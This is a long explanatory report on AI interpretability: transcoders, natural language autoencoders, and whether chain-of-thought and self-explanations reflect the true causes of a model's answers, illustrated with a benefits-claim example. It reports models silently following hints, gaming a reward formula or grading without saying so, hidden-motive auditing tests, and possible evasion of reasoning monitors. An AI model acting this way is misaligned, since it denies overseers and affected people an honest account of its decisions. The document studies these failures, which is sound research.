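A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation has roughly 8 billion parameters. With $e = 32$, each table has about 537 million entries, and the transcoder needs 32 tables for reading and 528 for writing. That comes to about 300 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the model has, and they take up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes each. For a model with the depth and width of Kimi K3, the formula gives about 7.3 trillion parameters.

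Separate transcoders for each layer need only two tables per layer, or about 34 billion parameters in the smaller example. But they usually need more features to perform as well as cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues found to be at least as good for the same amount of training compute.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, would take about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 3,844 hours, or about 160 days, for the 9-billion-parameter version. A company with many processors could do this easily, and would only have to do it once per model. After that, researchers' time is a bigger constraint than computing. An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for interventions. Researchers could do this for a disputed claim, but not for every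 refusal.

Other researchers can use *circuit-tracer*, a free program that draws the graphs and runs interventions on models for which transcoders already exist. Few have used the cross-layer version so far. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed only three further applications: a study of how a model compares numbers, an open-source extension and an analysis of multilingual models. They attribute this to the difficulty of training large transcoders and using the resulting circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in the 2025 studies, is now two years old. Tracing circuits directly in the original model avoids the need for a replacement model, but Ladner and Althoff wrote in September 2026 that this does not yet scale to the most advanced models.

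### Complete understanding or partial tools

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods that explain only part of a model. Some want to keep working towards a complete account of how neural networks compute, an aim they call ambitious interpretability. Others favour pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever partial tools help with a particular task.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for completeness in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as his personal view. He compares understanding a network's mechanisms to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program step by step instead of guessing what is wrong from a few printed messages. Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be hiding its aims. And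 someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

Gao acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so he proposes starting with weaker tests and making them harder as methods improve. He describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to work on advanced models. His own team instead gains rigour by training small models with few connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completed a simple sentence with the right name. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are much smaller units than heads. This comparison somewhat favours the new method because the team built its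 models to be easy to interpret.

Researchers on the pragmatic side doubt that such progress will carry over to the most advanced models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, lists several obstacles. Replacement methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When an analyst disables one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the intervention may understate what that part normally does. Modern systems also choose tokens at random, hold long conversations and use other programs, and the explanation of a result may span thousands of runs of the network. The team still considers pursuing complete understanding a reasonable bet, but wants to judge it, like any other approach, by whether it helps with real tasks.

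Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at DeepMind, recommends in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers work on tasks that have objective results and stand in for a larger safety goal. One such task is to find a secret aim that other researchers have trained into a model. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

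A reply to Gao questions whether complete understanding is possible even in principle. A model reflects more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about it with certainty, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. If they settle for a well-supported guess instead, it is unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one.

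Critics of the pragmatic approach have two main concerns. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another commenter, replying to Gao, warns that partial tools may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad behaviour, the model may learn to evade the detector. Understanding what causes the behaviour might let developers correct it directly.

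The dispute was still open in late 2026, when Barez and colleagues described the two positions as separate research programmes with different goals. They think models designed to be interpretable, like those of Gao's team, blur the boundary, because their designers make a practical change in pursuit of complete understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes the middle view that each position has identified something important and missed something else.

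Tools that trace only part of the computation can support a letter from the benefits office saying that the missing March record contributed to the refusal. To say that nothing else contributed, the office would need to rule out every other path through the network, including those hidden in error terms and fixed attention weights, and no current attribution graph can do that.

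## Translating internal states into sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of expert work to label and read. Turning activations directly into sentences would save much of that work. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), under the slogan "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

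### Two other ways to read an activation

The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation $h$ from an earlier layer, scores the vocabulary as the network normally does only after its last layer, and lists the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\bigr)$$

Here "norm" rescales the activation and $W_U$ is the table of parameters that converts the result into scores. Suppose an analyst applies the lens to the benefit claim at the word "March" and gets "missing", "absent" and "gap". She might guess that the activation represents the missing record, but she has to infer that connection herself from a list of tokens.

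Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. An analyst puts a model's activation into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, whether the model detected that a document was missing. Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about an instruction the original model received.

The question can suggest an answer, however. In the main paper on NLAs, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an oracle that was given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks and produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of the questions also raised or lowered their oracles' test scores by about 10 percent. An NLA gets no question, so it doesn't have this source of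 error.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation at a point in its prompt where the numbers for a token would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages and computes a new activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

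$$L = \operatorname{mean} \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\operatorname{mean} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

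The reconstructor is trained against a known correct answer, the original activation. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes descriptions more likely when they lead to a small reconstruction error.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers gave it a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked which features a language model would use at the end of each one to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm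 start.

The verbalizer therefore learns how to describe a model's thoughts from Claude's guesses about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Why a false sentence can give a good reconstruction

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show that it is true. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that consistently swaps words, such as "missing" and "complete". Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer AV writes, and let the reconstructor AR undo the swap before it reads the text:

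$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means the operation on the right comes first. The two swaps cancel, so the rebuilt activations and the FVE stay the same. But a caseworker who read the description would now believe that the March record was complete.

The proof shows what can happen in training but not how often it does. The warm start and the penalty both work against such private codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in Claude's NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. However, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial texts. In those runs, the reconstruction depended on false wording.

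Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a problem that can arise without any code. In their example, the first part of a description is that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

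For the benefit claim, a verbalizer might write that the file has no income record for March and that the model is leaning towards refusal for that reason. Training could reward the statement about the missing record without checking the statement about the model's reason. The claimant can confirm from her own file that the record is missing, but she needs the second statement to know why the model recommended refusal.

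### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations

The best evidence comes from editing descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written its own, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction $\Delta$, and added it to Claude's activation at that point:

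$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was high enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The change worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a "mouse" direction might make Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned, so the researchers ran another experiment where the edit did not contain the desired answer. They asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting direction, Claude gave odd numbers much more often.

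This result was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced Claude's choice, but argue that it could represent a belief about the reward, the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain outputs, because the same edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

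NLAs also helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

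The case is weaker evidence for NLAs than it first appears. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the odd behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause. Claude could guess the cause, as it could in the three other case studies they examined from the NLA paper. The NLA's hypothesis was right, but the researchers might have reached it without an NLA.

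An auditing test is harder to dismiss in this way. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data that had caused the motive found it in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

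Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also contain knowledge that a model does not report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions would add less for such a model.

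### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate. In the couplet experiment, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 NLA and compare them with the original texts. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics:

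| Type of claim | Example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about Korean historical records | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a particular historical figure | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still loosely connected to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors are easy to overlook because they fit the subject. In the benefit claim, the office's letter depends on a detail ("the March record is missing"), not just the theme ("a document is missing").

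Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read descriptions for their themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text, because true claims recur more often. The reconstructor is less helpful because, although deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training.

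All these figures are for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's processing are the ones that would explain a refusal, but they are harder to check, and nobody has comparable figures for them.

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing 1,517 of them, one at a time, in an NLA's descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. Only about 2 percent of the changes made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But the reconstruction remained accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and failed when he masked their content words, which suggests that the general subject matters much more than the specifics.

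An experiment cited by Denamganaï shows that a high FVE doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one warm-started on false statements that they had asked Claude to write about each text. After training, the two had nearly the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 0.7 percent of the second NLA's claims fitted the text. For the usual version, the share was 7.6 percent, down from 21 percent at the start of the main training, so training for reconstruction had made its descriptions less accurate.

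One possible reason is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when everything else it wrote was false. Those words may give the reconstructor most of the information it needs.

The results may not carry over to the most advanced models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the experimenters used 20,000 training documents instead of the 100,000 Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than the FVE of the NLA with the false warm start, so FVE is a poor guide to accuracy across models too.

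### Whether the descriptions help a reader

A description with many errors could still help someone choose between competing accounts. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then changed one or two facts to produce up to eight false versions of each account. Another language model, the judge, had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description.

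Some accounts can look more believable than others even without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore compared the judge's score $A$ with its score $A_0$ when it received a description from the wrong conversation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For Qwen, the description raised the judge's score from 0.56 to 0.615, closing about 12 percent of the gap between uninformed and perfect judgement. For Gemma, it closed about 25 percent. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 92 to 100 percent.

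The other methods were no better. The logit lens gave a gain of at most 7 percent, and an activation oracle for Gemma gave 19 percent. The oracle might do better in normal use, because Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text" and used a layer it was not trained on. The NLA descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from. They conveyed the subject but lost the facts needed to tell a true account from a slightly false one.

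A benefits office already has the claimant's file, so it needs to know how the model used the information, not what the file contains. In another test, Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions, then reran the model without each hint to check whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about its influence.

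Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor their improved NLAs led to better results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this, at least for simple hints, and suggests that activations can contain the information even when the description omits it.

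Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Claude predicted no better with NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. Where a change did affect the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal connection in only 0.6 percent of cases.

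The claimant asks the same kind of question when she wants to know whether the model would have recommended payment if she had sent the March record. An office can answer it by adding the record to her file and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could do the same in their test. They consider the failure mainly a warning about harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it classified the prompt as a likely test, which no simple change to the prompt can settle.

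### From a description to a test

Bazzani and Mossing substantially raised the share of true claims in an NLA's descriptions by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Longer training also made NLAs worse at identifying a text's historical period and at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

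NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing one layer at every position in a 5,000-token file would take about 2.5 million tokens, so an office would have to choose a few positions and could miss the important one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such tests are often unavailable when people most want an NLA, such as when they suspect a model has hidden aims. They propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about what the activation does, and labelling the second part a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

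The benefits office is in a better position, because it can test what it reads. If descriptions at several positions mention the claimant's district, an engineer has a reason to change the address and see whether the recommendation changes, both with and without the March record in the file. The office could then cite those results in its letter, but not the descriptions that prompted the test. The engineer should run the same test even if the descriptions never mention the district, because Denamganaï's NLAs never mentioned the hints that had changed the models' answers.

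## The reasons a model gives for itself

Asking the model why it recommended refusal takes little effort, and its reply could go straight into a letter. Many models also write out reasons unprompted, because developers now train them to reason in text before they answer.

### Reasoning text and rationales

Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought (CoT), comes before the answer. Attention can carry information from the reasoning to the point where the model produces "refuse", so the reasoning can help cause the answer. A rationale cannot have helped cause the answer because it is written afterward.

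The network produces both kinds of explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and no step in that process copies the causes of an output into words. As Eftekharizadeh points out, a rationale comes from a separate computation, which may not use the activations that led to the answer. The model could construct a plausible rationale from the question and the answer alone, just as a caseworker could write a refusal letter knowing only that a colleague had refused the application. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

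Reasoning text can also have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measures how much the written steps matter, using problems that the small model Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly. Jia and Mu changed one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

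On school mathematics problems, the model followed the changed step to a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases, and in 94.5 percent it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. It got wrong answers much more often on exam questions about general knowledge (22.3 percent) and on difficult reasoning tasks (40.9 percent).

These three figures are not quite comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others. But when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5 percent of the answers were wrong. The model apparently relies on its written reasoning mainly when the task is difficult for it.

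Even then, the reasoning may be an incomplete account. Jia and Mu tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model. In the benefit claim, a written step about the missing March record could contribute to the refusal, but the claimant's address could have made the model more likely to write that step.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's reasoning text mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to an option it had not chosen. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Because some answers change by chance, they adjusted the rate of mentions to account for such switches.

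The experiments used six kinds of hint. In one, the user wrote "I think the answer is (A)". In another, a black square marked the correct option in ten example questions and then appeared next to the hinted option in the real question. A third showed the model what looked like the program that would grade its answer. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarises the results, the rate at which models disclosed a hint they had used was often below 20 percent.

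*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that all 30 models still followed hints when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test in July 2026. Anthropic had written that its newer models hardly used such hints any more and that the test was therefore no longer informative. Newer Claude models did follow hints less than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose a wrong option marked with the black square on 24 percent of the eligible questions. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

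All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from how Redwood Research counted disclosures. When the hint is correct, the model can find sound arguments for the answer, so it is hard to tell whether its reasoning relied on the hint. But a difference of about 21 points remained when Redwood Research counted every mention of the hint. The benefit claim may be similar, since the missing March record gives the model a sound argument for refusal whatever led to the recommendation.

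The exact rates of disclosure depend on who judges the reasoning. Redwood Research used language models as judges, and Claude 3 Opus detected much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same texts. For many of the newest models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentions.

In these tests the hint was usually in the user's message or close to the question, whereas a claimant's address would reach the model inside a file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in 15 models with public parameters. They asked the models for help with questions such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's political views or other preferences, either in the user's message or in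 a document that the model received from another program. The information was also either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

They then calculated how often a model adapted its answer to the user without recording that decision in its reasoning:

$$\text{silent adaptation} = \text{share of answers that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record it})$$

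If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30 percent of those, the rate of silent adaptation is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent. In every model, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the information came from a document than when it came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and document ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference in silent adaptation between message and document by at most 7 points.

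If the model associates a district with refused claims, the district would influence the benefit decision in the least favourable way, through a document and by inference. The comparison is loose because adapting an answer to a user's politics is a different task from assessing a claim.

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers gave the models more computation for their answers, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

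The objection is fair if the question is whether reasoning text has any value, but it helps the benefits office less. The hint test counts only cases where the hint appears to have changed the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint leaves out the fact that made the difference. A letter that left out such a fact would be of little use to the claimant, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

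### Tasks that require written reasoning

Models can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines whether reasoning text is more informative when the hint itself takes some work to use. Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. One clue was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as a calculation involving the length of a phrase.

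METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In only three of them, the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is an impressive result, but the standard was lenient. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a text that shows the multiplication and the addition passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, the results were unreliable even for complicated clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

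Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points in the least affected models and 38 in GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points. Dhoot acknowledges that some of this improvement may come from models ignoring difficult hints. However, models that did follow one usually worked through it openly.

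Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the models in Dhoot's study could not multiply multi-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. As models improve, they may need to write down less of their reasoning. But models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against systems that monitor their reasoning.

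Anthropic's own assessments of its 2026 models are mixed. The company says that Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects well what the model goes on to do. But according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Mythos 5 also sometimes takes into account how its output will be graded without writing this down.

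A capable model can notice that one of three months is missing, or respond to the name of a district, without a long calculation. The results for simple hints are therefore probably the better guide to the benefit claim.

### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, whereas hint experiments look for one planted cause. If a model really refused a claim because a record was missing, a reader of its explanation should be able to predict that it will approve a similar claim that includes the record.

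The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieved, the same measure Denamganaï used for NLA descriptions. For example, if the predictors are right in 70 percent of cases without the explanation and 80 percent with it, they gain 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is about 33 percent.

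All 18 models the researchers tested, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had gains of 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain ranged by subject from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes, and for some combinations of model and dataset it was indistinguishable from zero or negative.

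Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 13 percent for the smallest Gemma model. For most of the larger models, the share was between 6 and 8 percent, including 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

The Moral Machine dataset contains dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. In one, the car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle cannot explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

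A benefits letter could conceal unequal treatment in the same way, by citing a neutral rule about missing documents that the model applies only in some districts. Anyone who saw only one case would find nothing wrong with the letter. But Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models in their study mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant information, rather than concealing unequal treatment. On the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

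Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some, but not most, of the failures. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91 percent, compared with 35 percent from the model's explanations.

### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

An explanation can be good without coming from self-knowledge, because another model could guess the reason from the same case and answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other families.

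The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the reasoning text a model wrote before answering, which other models did not see. But the Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning text, also had a small advantage.

The same figures show that an outsider's guess provided most of the gain. A letter based on the model's own explanation may therefore be little better than one written by a different system that never assessed the claim.

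In another kind of test, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged access to their own workings. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. One version of each model learned from examples of its own behaviour, and another learned from examples of the other model's. With privileged access, each model should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did.

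The two results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues studied free-text explanations from more capable models, while Karvonen and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions after training. Neither result supports treating a model as an authority on its own reasons.

### Training for faithful explanations

Models learn to write explanations during training, so developers might be able to train them to write more faithful ones. Ordinary training helps only a little. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises Anthropic's 2025 experiments, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

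Training that targets hints works better on hints than elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points in a hint experiment, but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They tried to avoid this by training on behaviour that occurred in real conversations without being planted, the kind they had also used to test NLAs. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted story into one about psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

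After training on such cases, models became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The improvement carried over to new kinds of conversation and to hint experiments that were not part of the training. But at best, the trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider.

Training models to explain themselves in free text was less successful. A large Qwen model correctly attributed its answer to a hint 68 percent of the time after training, up from 59 percent, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak readers make better predictions. They misled strong readers because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An office that trained its model this way might get letters that sound more precise but are no more accurate.

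Other methods do not change the model's parameters. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contradicts an explanation and scores it by whether the model's answer changes, as it should if the explanation gave the real reason. It then revises the explanation repeatedly to raise this score, and reports consistent improvements. But a model might change its answer because it has read a contradiction, even if the stated reason played no part in the original answer. A higher score is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new case.

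Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a direction associated with disclosure to the activations of three small models. The models then mentioned more of the hints they used, but used hints about as often as before. This would give the claimant a better chance of learning that her address counted against her, but it would not stop the address from being used that way.

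### Useful on average, uncertain in one case

Mayne and colleagues argue that these results are a reason to keep using self-explanations despite their faults. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more sceptical, describing reasoning text as neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It also notes that people increasingly rely on such text in medicine and law.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. An engineer who reads explanations of thousands of refusals can learn a lot even if some are wrong. If many mention missing records, she knows what to test first. The claimant has only one explanation and needs it to be true. If 7 percent of an office's letters were highly misleading, 700 of every 10,000 people it refused would receive one, and no one could tell from the text which letters these were. Mayne and colleagues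 caution that their score measures the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues add a third quality to plausibility and faithfulness, actionability, which means that an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They consider self-explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, but say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Suppose the letter gives the missing March record as the reason for refusal, and the claimant spends two weeks getting it from a former employer. If her address was enough for the model to recommend refusal, it will do so again even with the record.

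A faithful explanation can also be useless if it is too technical for its reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore suggest that language models could put the results of other explanation methods into plain words, with a check that the wording adds no causes missing from those results. The benefits office could run the model on changed versions of the file and have it describe the results to the claimant.

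They also suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to assess, and barring the model from making the decision. A caseworker can check whether the March record is missing and whether the rules require refusal without knowing anything about the network. But the model still selects which arguments to present. If the address made it leave out the rule that the office must first ask for a missing record, the caseworker could check every argument presented and still wrongly refuse the claim.

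## When a simplified explanation misleads its reader

Any explanation short enough for a letter leaves out almost everything that happened inside the model. The benefits office could not send the claimant billions of numbers, and she could not use them if it did. Leaving things out is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is hard to tell harmless omissions from misleading ones.

### False models that help people understand

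Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a law that they know to be false:

$$PV = nRT$$

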